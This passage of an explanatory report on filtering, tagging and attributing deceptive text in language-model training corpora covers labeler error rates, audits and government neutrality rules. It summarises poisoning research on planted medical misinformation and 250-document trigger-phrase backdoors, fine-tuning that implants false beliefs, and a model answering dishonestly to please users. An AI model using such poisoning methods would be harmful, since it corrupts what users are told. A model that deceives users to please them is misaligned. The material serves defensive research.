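The scores themselves provide some evidence on that question. Truthdig's *Trump's FTC Wages War on Media Criticism* lists several that a *Wall Street Journal* editorial had pointed out. Fox News (69.5) scored higher than the liberal channel MS NOW (49.5), and the conservative *National Review* (92.5) scored higher than CNN (80). The scores therefore do not simply follow ideology, but examples from a few well-known outlets cannot rule out a smaller bias across thousands of sites. Replacing human raters with a language model would not end the argument, because models' ratings have a political skew.

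The FTC's orders apply to advertising agencies, so an AI developer can still buy NewsGuard's ratings. But much of NewsGuard's business comes from companies that advise advertisers, and if it loses that income, it may have to review fewer sites.

### Federal demands for neutral AI

President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, also set two principles for the language models the government buys. Under "truth-seeking", models must put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

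Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must include the principles in new contracts for language models, and may ask developers what they did during pretraining that would affect factual accuracy. A developer that filtered a corpus for falsehood might therefore have to explain the filter to a government customer.

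Supporters of the neutrality requirement argue that officials and the public need reliable answers from government systems, free of a developer's hidden political agenda. Critics mostly accept that aim but doubt anyone can define neutrality clearly enough for a contract. In an interview for *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), procurement-law specialist Jessica Tillipman called the requirement technically and contractually unworkable.

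The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, removed most references to the principles from its own contract clause in autumn 2026. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said people could interpret this phrase very differently. The agency replied that it had worked closely with critics and clarified its definitions.

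The Defense Department kept the principles in its October guidance. If an official reports an answer that seems to violate them, the contractor has 15 business days to respond, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*. Lyskawa (2026), in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, reports that officials could apply the guidance's broad wording unevenly.

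The two principles can conflict when a scientific claim is politically divisive. Suppose a developer marks pages that deny that climate change exists as false. The truth-seeking principle supports the label, but an official who considers the subject partisan might object. The developer could answer with the evidence, the date of the judgment and the reason for treating the claim as settled, none of which the official could check if the label were only "false".

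## What do these error rates mean across billions of documents?

Even if everyone agreed on what counts as deceptive, a labeler with a low error rate would make an enormous number of mistakes on a web corpus. Suppose a corpus holds one billion documents, 2% of them deceptive, and a developer removes everything flagged by a labeler with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate.

| | Deceptive | Acceptable | Total |
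|---|---|---|---|
| In the corpus | 20 million | 980 million | 1,000 million |
| Removed | 18 million | 98 million | 116 million |
| Kept | 2 million | 882 million | 884 million |

About 15.5% of the flagged documents are deceptive (18 of every 116), so the developer loses more than five acceptable documents for every deceptive one removed. The kept text is still 0.2% deceptive.

With a false positive rate of 1%, the developer would lose only 9.8 million acceptable documents, and precision would rise to 65%. The kept text would still be 0.2% deceptive, because the labeler would miss the same 2 million documents. Lowering the false positive rate saves good text, but how much deceptive text survives depends largely on recall. To reach 90% precision in this example, the labeler would need a false positive rate of 0.2%.

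A developer with plenty of text might accept losing 10% of the good documents if the losses were random. They seldom are.

### Why an average error rate hides the damage

Suppose 10 million of the acceptable documents are rebuttals of false claims, and the labeler flags 10.2% of them, as GPT-4 did with rebuttals of vaccine misinformation. About a million corrections disappear. The average false positive rate can still look excellent:

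| Acceptable documents | Number | False positive rate | Wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals | 10 million | 10.2% | 1.0 million |
| Everything else | 970 million | 0.9% | 8.7 million |
| All | 980 million | 1.0% | 9.8 million |

Rebuttals are so rare that they barely affect the average. A labeler that removed all 10 million of them and made no other mistake would also have a false positive rate of about 1%.

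Misses can cluster in the same way. If 1 million of the 20 million deceptive documents mislead by omission, a labeler could miss all of them, catch 95% of the rest, and still have a recall of 90%.

### Working out prevalence from the flagged share

The 2% in the example is an assumption. A developer who runs a labeler on a real corpus sees only the share of documents it flags, which mixes correct flags with false ones:

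flagged share = recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Rearranging this gives the prevalence:

prevalence = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

In the example, the labeler flags 11.6% of the corpus, so prevalence is (0.116 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 2%. Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from imperfect test results. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges.

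The estimated prevalence is very sensitive to the assumed false positive rate. If the developer assumed 9% instead of 10%, the formula would give 3.2%. At 12%, it would give −0.5%, which is impossible.

Ott, Cardie and Hancock (2012) ran into this problem in *Estimating the Prevalence of Deception in Online Review Communities*, when they applied a fake-review classifier to positive reviews of Chicago hotels on six websites. The formula often gave negative prevalence estimates. To measure the false positive rate, they had assumed a random sample of each site's reviews was truthful, so any fakes in it would have made that rate look too high.

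The researchers got more plausible estimates from a model that treated recall and the false positive rate as uncertain and kept prevalence between 0 and 100%. It estimated that about 2% of reviews were fake on Hotels.com, which required reviewers to have booked, and about 6% on TripAdvisor, which did not. Nobody knew the true rates, so the researchers trusted the differences between sites more than the figures. They had also measured recall only on fake reviews written by paid online workers, and those written by hotel employees read differently.

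Error rates measured on one kind of text can be badly wrong for another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), the model Mistral Large graded two smaller models' answers to exam questions. The formula divides by the difference between recall and the false positive rate, which is 0.80 in the example above. In Fiedler's test, the difference was 0.40 and 0.52 for the two models' mathematics answers, and 0.38 and 0.09 for their biology answers. When the difference is 0.09, a mistake of one percentage point in the false positive rate shifts the estimate by about ten points. In one biology comparison, using one shared set of error rates for both models made the better one look clearly worse.

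Having people label a random sample of the corpus can be simpler. With 1,000 documents, the margin of error on a prevalence of 2% is about 0.9 percentage points. If the developer instead used 1,000 acceptable documents to measure the false positive rate of 10%, the formula's estimate of that prevalence could fall anywhere from −0.4% to 4.3%.

PPI++, which Fiedler found more stable than the formula, combines the two approaches. It starts with the estimate from human labels and uses the labeler only to adjust it. Suppose people find that 2.5% of a sample is deceptive, and the labeler flags 12.6% of the sample but 11.6% of the corpus. The sample probably contains a slightly higher share of deceptive documents than the corpus. With a weight of 0.15 on the labeler, the estimate falls by 0.15 × 1 percentage point, to 2.35%.

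### Estimates for real corpora

The available estimates mostly count something easier to detect than falsehood, such as pages from particular publishers. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) examined about 2.3 million documents that appeared in both GPT-2's training data and an open imitation of it. At least 272,000 of them (12%) came from news sites with low or mixed reliability ratings. Both corpora contained only pages linked from Reddit, so the figure may not apply to a general crawl. Many articles on news sites with these ratings are also accurate.

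The choice of denominator matters too. In a collection of posts on X, *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) found that 0.82% of all posts linked to low-credibility sources. Only 2.2% of the posts had sources that could be rated, and 37% of those had low credibility. Neither percentage measures the credibility of sources in the unrated posts.

Other studies have counted state media, which includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as propaganda outlets. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched the FineWeb corpora for pages from these outlets. State media made up 0.36% of English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025, but 7.8% of all Belarusian pages and 17.8% of all Uyghur ones.

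Among English state media pages, the proportion from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% to 93%, but these outlets' share of all English pages rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18%. Much of the change came after 2024, when many independent broadcasters blocked web crawlers.

State-influenced text also clusters by topic. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared Chinese documents in the CulturaX corpus with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or distributed. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, closely matched the wording of those articles. The project's page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, reports that the share reached 24% among documents that mentioned Communist Party plenums. Matching text isn't necessarily false, but a developer who looked only at the average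 would miss how much of the text on some political subjects comes from one source.

Mendu and colleagues came closer to measuring misleading text when they labeled 0.2% of Common Crawl pages as promoting "ideological harm", which includes misinformation. Such a low figure is uncertain because, by the prevalence formula, a false positive rate of 0.2% would be enough to explain every flagged page.

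### Noisy labels and aggressive filters

A developer can compensate for an unreliable labeler by lowering its threshold to raise recall. Rathi and Radford (2026) studied this approach in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They filtered medical knowledge, not falsehood, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge a developer might want a model to lack. Their classifier labeled individual tokens, so they could remove a medical phrase and keep the rest of the document.

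With accurate labels, this worked very well. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents reduced this ability much less, to about the level of an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the computing power.

The researchers then flipped some of the labels at random. Their best classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and flipping one label in ten would raise that to about 19%. Even small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective, although each further increase did less harm than the one before.

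Lowering the threshold helped because the filter then removed nearly all of the medical text. It also removed a good deal of other text. Larger models could still learn other subjects from what remained, but performance on those subjects fell too. Rathi and Radford conclude that a weak classifier can still make an effective filter if the developer has enough computing power. Their evidence is indirect, because they varied the threshold of their best classifier instead of testing a weak one.

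Suppose a lower threshold in the billion-document example raised recall to 99% and the false positive rate to 40%. The share of deceptive documents in the kept text would fall from 0.2% to 0.03%, but the filter would also remove 392 million acceptable documents.

This tradeoff is riskier when filtering falsehoods than when filtering medical text. Medical text has a recognisable vocabulary, and Rathi and Radford wanted to remove true medical statements along with false ones. A falsehood filter has to keep true statements about the same subjects. If it detects the subject rather than the falsehood, an aggressive threshold could remove most of the accurate text about vaccines along with the false text, and a larger model cannot learn from corrections that have been removed. A truth labeler's errors are also unlikely to be random, unlike the flipped labels in the experiment.

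### How little false text can affect a model

Deceptive text that makes up 0.2% of a corpus may matter, because much smaller amounts of bad text have changed models' behaviour. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises an experiment in which Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training dataset. Harmful completions rose by 4.8% when misinformation made up only 0.001% of the training data, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. Scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

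The labeler would need a recall of about 99.96% to get the kept text in the example down to 0.001% deceptive, with the false positive rate still at 10%. None of the labelers tested in earlier sections comes close to that on realistic web text. The comparison is imperfect because most deceptive web pages have nothing to do with medicine.

The number of bad documents may matter more than their share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. Adding 250 such documents was enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger while otherwise behaving normally, but adding 100 was not. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

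This experiment tested a hidden trigger, not a false claim. A rare trigger phrase has little or no competition from ordinary text, while a false claim about vaccines competes with many accurate pages. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the behaviour would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened it. The result therefore does not show that any 250 false pages can teach a model a false claim.

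The result is more worrying for subjects that few pages discuss. Ferentinos and colleagues call these "data voids" and warn that people can fill them with misleading pages. Suppose 30 shops make a false claim about an obscure remedy and three doctors publish warnings against it. A filter that misses the shops' pages and removes the doctors' warnings leaves only the false claim, even if its error rate across the whole corpus is low.

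Pages from deliberate campaigns already appear in public crawls. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found about 40,000 English pages from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. That is far more than 250, but very small compared with the roughly two billion pages in each monthly crawl.

A page's presence in a crawl does not prove that a model learned from it. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B the opening of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, and the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce anything from another Russian operation, which had nearly 10,000 archived pages. Meta may have filtered out those pages before training.

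### How to audit a filter

An audit needs random samples of both the removed text, to measure precision, and the kept text, to find what the labeler missed. The sample sizes below are for the billion-document example with a 10% false positive rate.

| Sample | Size | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Removed documents | 1,000 | Precision, to within about 2 percentage points |
| Kept documents | 20,000 | How much deceptive text survives, from about 45 deceptive documents |
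| Acceptable documents of one kind, drawn before filtering | 300 for each kind | The false positive rate for that kind, to within about 3 points if it is near 10% |

The sample of kept documents has to be large because deceptive documents are rare among them. If auditors found none in a sample of 1,000, the deceptive share would probably be below 0.3%, which could still mean more than 2.5 million documents. Auditors can find misses faster by checking documents that scored just below the threshold, but they should report those results separately because these documents don't represent the kept text as a whole.

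The third row is meant to catch clustered errors. A random sample of 1,000 acceptable documents would contain only about ten rebuttals, too few to measure an error rate, so the auditor should sample rebuttals, satire, fiction, news reports and advocacy separately.

Each language also needs its own sample. A filter that removed all state media would hardly affect English but would delete more than a sixth of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb. Li and colleagues found that 6.8% of Māori pages came from state media, but those outlets were all independent broadcasters.

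To check for viewpoint bias, the auditor should compare false positive rates on acceptable documents from, for example, left-leaning and right-leaning publishers covering the same topics. Comparing only the share of pages removed would be misleading, because one group may publish more falsehoods. The auditor should run the same check across dialects. *RealToxicityPrompts* warns that filtering with a common toxicity detector could remove a disproportionate amount of text by African American authors.

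Sampling every combination of genre, language and viewpoint would require checking too many documents. Ten genres, five languages and three viewpoints make 150 combinations, or 45,000 documents at 300 per combination. Sampling each of the 18 categories separately takes 5,400, and the auditor can add combinations that seem risky, such as rebuttals in Uyghur.

People who check the samples should not know which documents the labeler flagged, since that could influence their answers. They should check medical and scientific claims against specialist sources, not with a second language model.

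The developer should repeat the audit after changing the threshold or adding a new crawl. When independent broadcasters blocked crawlers in 2024, the mix of English state media changed within months. A change in the mix can change a labeler's average error rate even if the labeler stays the same.

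## What does a model learn when deceptive text is removed, tagged or attributed?

A developer who knows how often a labeler errs must still decide what to do with the pages it flags. Removing them is the simplest choice. The table applies five options to the silver-drop seller's page.

| Option | What the developer does with the page | What the labeler must supply | Cost of a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
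| Remove | Deletes it | A yes-or-no verdict | The model loses a good page or learns from a false one |
| Down-weight | Makes it count for less in training | A probability | A good page has less influence |
| Tag | Puts a marker such as "unreliable" in front of it | A verdict, or only the site's address | The model may discount a good page, and the tag becomes less informative |
| Rewrite | Replaces the false claim with a correct one | The exact claim and the right answer | The developer adds a new falsehood to the corpus |
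| Attribute | Records that this shop made this claim on this date | The speaker, source and date | The record names the wrong speaker or presents a claim as a fact |

Down-weighting uses the labeler's uncertainty. A page with a 70% chance of being deceptive could count 0.3 times as much as a normal page, whereas removal allows only a weight of 0 or 1. Rewriting is the hardest option, because the labeler has to supply the right answer as well as detect the wrong one. Rewriting also erases the evidence that anyone made the original claim.

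### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Removal can work well when the target is a topic. *Deep Ignorance*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes an attempt to keep models from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon. A filter searched more than 400 million documents for about 6,000 specialist terms and flagged every document that contained at least two. A small classifier could then review the flagged documents and return the harmless ones to the corpus.

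The group trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. In the most successful version, they filtered the main stage of pretraining with the term list alone and used the classifier only in a short final stage. The full paper, also called *Deep Ignorance* (2025), reports that this removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage and 4.96% in the final one.

The filtered models did little better than guessing on about 1,200 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, but they lost almost no general knowledge. They still scored noticeably below the unfiltered model after further training on 300 million tokens of papers on the subject.

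Anthropic's filter had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on general tests did not fall significantly.

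The same project shows why developers should test a labeler on real pages. On synthetic documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written criteria had the highest F1 (0.96), followed by a small fine-tuned classifier (0.94). But when the researchers filtered real data with the small classifier and Sonnet in sequence, the model trained on that data scored slightly higher on hazardous knowledge instead of lower. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic ones. A deception labeler tested on invented lies could fail in the same way.

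### Why falsehood is not a topic

A weapons filter can remove everything on a subject such as how to make a pathogen, because the developer wants the model to know nothing about it. A falsehood filter has to keep the accurate pages on a subject so that the model can correct false claims. A model that has read nothing about silver and diabetes, for example, can't tell a user that silver drops don't treat the disease. A list of terms can't separate the accurate pages from the false ones.

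The harm from removing too much text also differs between hazardous biology and falsehoods. EleutherAI's term list cut about 10% of the training data with little effect on most tests, and the group concluded that filtering too little was the more common problem. That conclusion is reasonable for hazardous biology, where plenty of other text teaches general skills, but it is a poor guide for falsehoods because the acceptable pages that a falsehood filter removes are often those that correct false claims.

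A filtered model can also pick up the removed material from text it is given later. When EleutherAI put the abstract of a relevant paper in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it almost as well as the unfiltered one. A model trained without the silver-drop claim could likewise get it from a search result, and might have less background information to weigh against it.

### The case against filtering

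Some researchers doubt that large models need filtered text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared random samples of Common Crawl with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. They measured loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

Small models did better when trained on filtered text. On a sample of 670 million tokens, however, models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered version after enough passes through the data. Even adding pages with their words in random order improved the 330-million-parameter model's results in most cases. The researchers estimate that for a full crawl of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text would start to give better results than one standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations of training. That is some 2,000 times the largest training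 run they cite, so filtering is still useful.

Mohri and colleagues explain this by arguing that a large enough model can process junk separately from useful text. The model has to tell the two apart, which is easy with random words but not with a false page that looks like a true one. They make an exception for such pages, and expect that a model would learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France if enough pages said so. They did not train a model to check this.

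They argue instead that such text is rare. For exam questions in four subjects, they searched Common Crawl for pages with matching keywords and had GPT-5 mini compare each page with the correct answer. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 pages supported the answer and 0.23 contradicted it. In astronomy, the averages were 2.03 and 0.14.

This is reassuring about textbook facts, but few people have a motive to lie about subjects like astronomy. The ratio could be much worse for claims about miracle cures or election fraud. The study therefore weakens the case for filtering out badly written or repetitive pages more than it weakens the case for filtering out convincing falsehoods.

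### Does a model need to read lies to recognise them?

Another objection to removal is that a model needs examples of deception to detect it. A model trained without any phishing messages might not warn a user about one, and it would be poor at labeling deception in the next corpus.

Some indirect evidence supports this. Mohri and colleagues cite work by Kenneth Li and others, who argue that pretraining on toxic text gives a model a better internal representation of toxicity, which makes toxic behaviour easier to remove later. EleutherAI also observes that filtering seems to work for hazardous biology but not for toxicity. One possible reason is that hazardous biology consists of specialised facts that a model can't easily infer, while insults can be built from ordinary language. Lying may be more like insulting, since a model that has learned what is true can produce a lie by stating the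 opposite.

The objection is strongest against a filter that removes everything about deception. A more precise filter would delete a phishing message but keep a bank's warning that quotes it, and the warning probably teaches a model more about deception. But labelers often confuse the two, so in practice a filter may remove both.

### Tagging pages with their web address

Tagging avoids this loss because the model still trains on the page. The easiest tag to add is the site's address, because the crawler has already recorded it and no one has to judge whether the page is true.

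Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each document's web address, such as "en.wikipedia.org", before its text for the first 90% of pretraining. The model learned to predict the document but not the address. For the last 10%, called the cooldown, the researchers left the addresses out so that the model would also work without them.

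The table compares models with 1.6 billion parameters. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Training | Average of ten tests | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 160 billion tokens | 55.7 | 35.2 |
| Standard, with stricter selection of text | 56.0 | 37.8 |
| Standard, 240 billion tokens | 56.7 | 37.8 |
| With addresses, 160 billion tokens | 56.7 | 38.5 |

Training with web addresses gave the same average score as training on 50% more data. It also raised the TruthfulQA score by 3.3 points, compared with 2.6 for more data or stricter selection. Each result comes from a single training run, so the 0.7-point difference is too small to show that addresses improve truthfulness more than the other methods do.

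Scrambled addresses also worked, so Gao and colleagues concluded that the tag mainly shows which documents belong together. The model can then learn what each group is like from the documents themselves, without a label marking any site as unreliable.

A user can also add a web address to a question. Without examples in the prompt, the model answered 54.7% of a set of common-sense questions correctly. Its accuracy rose to 60.9% with the address of a trivia site and fell to 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content.

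A simple calculation shows why the address matters at this stage. Suppose 60% of the pages about silver and diabetes come from sellers, who all say the drops work, and 40% come from medical sites, which all say they don't. A model that predicts these pages perfectly has learned:

probability of an answer = sum over sources of (share of pages from the source × probability that the source gives the answer)

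Without an address, the model gives "they work" a probability of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0, or 60%. With a medical site's address, the probability is zero. The address lets the model separate the two groups but doesn't change how many pages each group has, so even a perfect predictor still assigns 60% when there is no address, unless later training teaches it to answer as a reliable source would.

The drawback is that someone could supply the seller's address instead. Chen and colleagues similarly point out that a model trained on tagged text still learns any dangerous knowledge in it, so a user may be able to extract that knowledge. This is less worrying for falsehoods, because learning what sellers claim can make a model more useful.

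### When tags make a model worse

Tags can also stop a model from learning to recognise sources for itself. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, tested this with artificial languages, so that they knew exactly what each tag meant. Five choices, each between two sets of rules, determined the grammar of each sequence, giving 32 possible grammars. A tag revealed one of the choices.

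The researchers trained models with different numbers of tags, leaving the tags off half of the training sequences. They then gave each model the start of a sequence, without tags, and counted how often it completed the sequence grammatically.

| Symbols in the prompt | Trained without tags | With one tag | With five tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 80% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 82% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 88% | 83% |
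| 50 | 83% | 86% | 82% |

The model trained with five tags had relied on them to identify the grammar and could not identify it from a short prompt. With longer prompts, it largely caught up. Many questions to a chatbot are also short, such as "Do silver drops cure diabetes?" That question gives few clues about whether the answer should sound like a seller or a doctor, so a model that had depended on web addresses might choose the wrong one.

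These experiments used small models and artificial languages, and Gao and colleagues found no such collapse on real text. The results for one tag are also encouraging. An "unreliable" tag carries much less information than a full description of the source, so it may do less harm.

### Can a model learn to distrust a tag?

An "unreliable" tag helps only if the model learns less from the pages that carry it. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using two meaningless strings of letters as tags. They fine-tuned (further trained) an existing model on statements that gave famous people code names, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Questions and answers about the code names always agreed with the statements under one tag and contradicted those under the other.

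The researchers then trained the model on new statements with the same tags but no questions or answers. The model used the new code names more when they came with the tag that had been reliable before. Nothing in the new data showed which tag was reliable, so the model had learned this in the earlier stage.

The effect was small, but it grew with the size of the model and with how closely the tags matched the truth. A noisy labeler would therefore make its tags less effective. When asked directly whom a code name stood for, the model did better on statements with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable tag, a result that remains unexplained.

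### Documents marked as false

Plain warnings worked much less well in *Believe It or Not*, an experiment in which Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents supporting a single false claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The claims tested ranged from plausible (Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane) to absurd (a wrong law of gravity).

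When the documents carried no warning, the model often learned the claim well enough to use it in related tasks and defend it when another model argued against it. The researchers then changed the documents in several ways.

| Change | Effect on how far the model took up the claim |
|---|---|
| A sentence at the top saying the document is false | Weaker for absurd claims, little or no change for plausible ones |
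| A longer warning that identifies the false parts | Much the same |
| Real, invented or no named experts and institutions | No clear difference |
| Chats that tell the model to pretend the claim is true | The model did not take up the claim |

The model could understand the warnings. When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily recognised that they were false. It still learned plausible claims from them, which are the claims where an effective warning matters most.

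One likely reason is that training rewards a model only for predicting the next word. The text that follows the warning on a page about self-repairing concrete is the same whether or not the claim is true, so learning the claim helps the model predict that text. But in the code-name experiment, the model was also trained on answers that contradicted the statements under the unreliable tag, so discounting those statements improved its predictions.

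Slocum and colleagues suggest that, given the instruction to pretend, the model learned the claims as part of a role and stopped using them when the instruction was gone. The instruction helped less at the top of an ordinary document than in a chat, so this remedy would not transfer easily to web pages.

This implies that writing "this page is false" above the silver-drop seller's text in a corpus may not keep a model from learning that the drops work. Fact-checks that repeat a false story at length may have the same problem, since the longer warning resembled a short fact-check.

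But the experiment fine-tuned a Llama model that had already finished its training, and half of the new documents repeated a single claim that none of the others corrected. In pretraining, the same tag could appear on millions of pages about different subjects, alongside accurate pages that contradict the tagged ones, so the model would have more opportunity to learn what the tag means. On the other hand, a model early in pretraining can't yet read a warning in English. The experiment is a good reason to test tags before relying on them, but it can't show that they would fail in pretraining.

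### Recording who said what

A more radical proposal is to stop treating web pages as statements of fact. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a design called Scientist AI, which would estimate how likely statements are to be true instead of continuing text. Its training data would contain two kinds of record:

- A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computer program or a proven statement.
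- A communication act records that someone said something, with the source, place and date.

Nearly every web page would become a communication act, a record that a source made a claim. In one of the paper's examples, the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The record is true even though the claim is false. The silver-drop seller's page would become "The shop's website stated in 2026: silver drops cure diabetes."

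During training, the model would have to explain why people made the statements in the records. The possible explanations for each claim must include that it is true. For example, the seller might say that the drops work because it's true, or because saying so makes money.

Suppose the model starts with a 20% probability that the drops work. If sellers would make the claim 90% of the time whether or not it was true, a seller's page leaves that probability at 20%. If a doctor would deny the claim 90% of the time when it was false and 10% of the time when it was true, a denial lowers the odds that the drops work from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.1/0.9, or about 0.028, which is a probability of 2.7%. A hundred more sellers' pages would not change that probability, but a method that counts pages would rate the claim as true.

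This works only if the model learns why sellers make the claim. Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough data, the best explanations of what people say will usually include facts about the world, because those facts tend to cause people's beliefs. They also assume that "X is true" will keep its intended meaning on subjects where the data contain few direct observations. They say developers should test both assumptions. A misconception that people sincerely hold and pass on could be a difficult case, because it may look like a fact that many people have noticed.

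The proposal also excludes data that someone has selected to steer the model towards harmful results. On the open web, networks of propaganda sites may be trying to do something similar.

Attribution would greatly reduce the need for truth labels, but it would still need a labeler to:

- separate measurements and proofs from reports of them
- name the right speaker, including when one page quotes another
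- record the date and source
- turn text such as "Hello!" into something that can be true or false, such as "The owner said hello."

Mistakes in the first task do the most damage. If the labeler records the seller's claim as an observation, the model treats the claim as settled. The opposite error, recording a measurement as someone's claim, only loses the model some evidence. The design therefore records text as a communication act unless there is a strong reason not to.

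The paper sets out what the labeling must achieve but gives no complete method. Language models were poor at identifying speakers in Murzaku and Rambow's tests, though newer ones are probably better. The design also requires training a new kind of model from scratch, so a developer can't adopt it just by reformatting an existing corpus.

### Truthful answers and honest ones

Cleaner data may make a model's answers more accurate without making the model more honest. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers follow from its evidence and are not chosen for their effects. Such a predictor can be wrong. The same distinction applies to a chatbot's answers about silver drops:

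| What the model's evidence supports | What it answers | True? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drops don't work | They don't work | Yes | Yes |
| The drops work | They work | No | Yes |
| The drops don't work | They work, to please the user | No | No |
| The drops work | They don't work, to please the user | Yes | No |

Removing the sellers' pages could move a model from the second row to the first. It would not directly fix the problem in the third row, where the model has the right information but gives the wrong answer. That behaviour may come from imitating people who lie, or from later training that rewards pleasing answers. Removing deceptive text might reduce the imitation, but it would not change the rewards.

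No published experiment seems to have removed or tagged deceptive text in a pretraining corpus and then measured whether the resulting model was more honest. The TruthfulQA scores come from tagging all web pages, and they measure only whether answers are true.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) comes closer to measuring honesty, because its tests cover misaligned behaviour and traits such as manipulativeness. The researchers added synthetic documents that portrayed AI systems positively, and tested whether also filtering out existing discussion of AI helped. Filtering made a marginal difference in most settings, which they judged not worth the complexity and the risk of losing useful data. Most discussion of AI isn't deceptive, so the result may not apply to lies on the web. But the result suggests that a developer who wants honest behaviour should also try adding examples of it.

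A direct test would train the same model on four versions of one corpus: untouched, with deceptive pages removed, with those pages tagged, and with an equal number of random pages removed. The last version would show whether any effect of removal came from losing deceptive text or just from having less text. Researchers would have to measure accuracy and honesty separately.

Slocum and colleagues' methods could help with the second measurement. When they only instructed a model to assert a false claim, it often abandoned the claim under questioning, and its internal activity differed from its activity on true statements. Signs like these could show when a model says something that contradicts its own information. The test should also give the model a reason to mislead, for example by having it answer customers' questions for a shop that sells silver drops.
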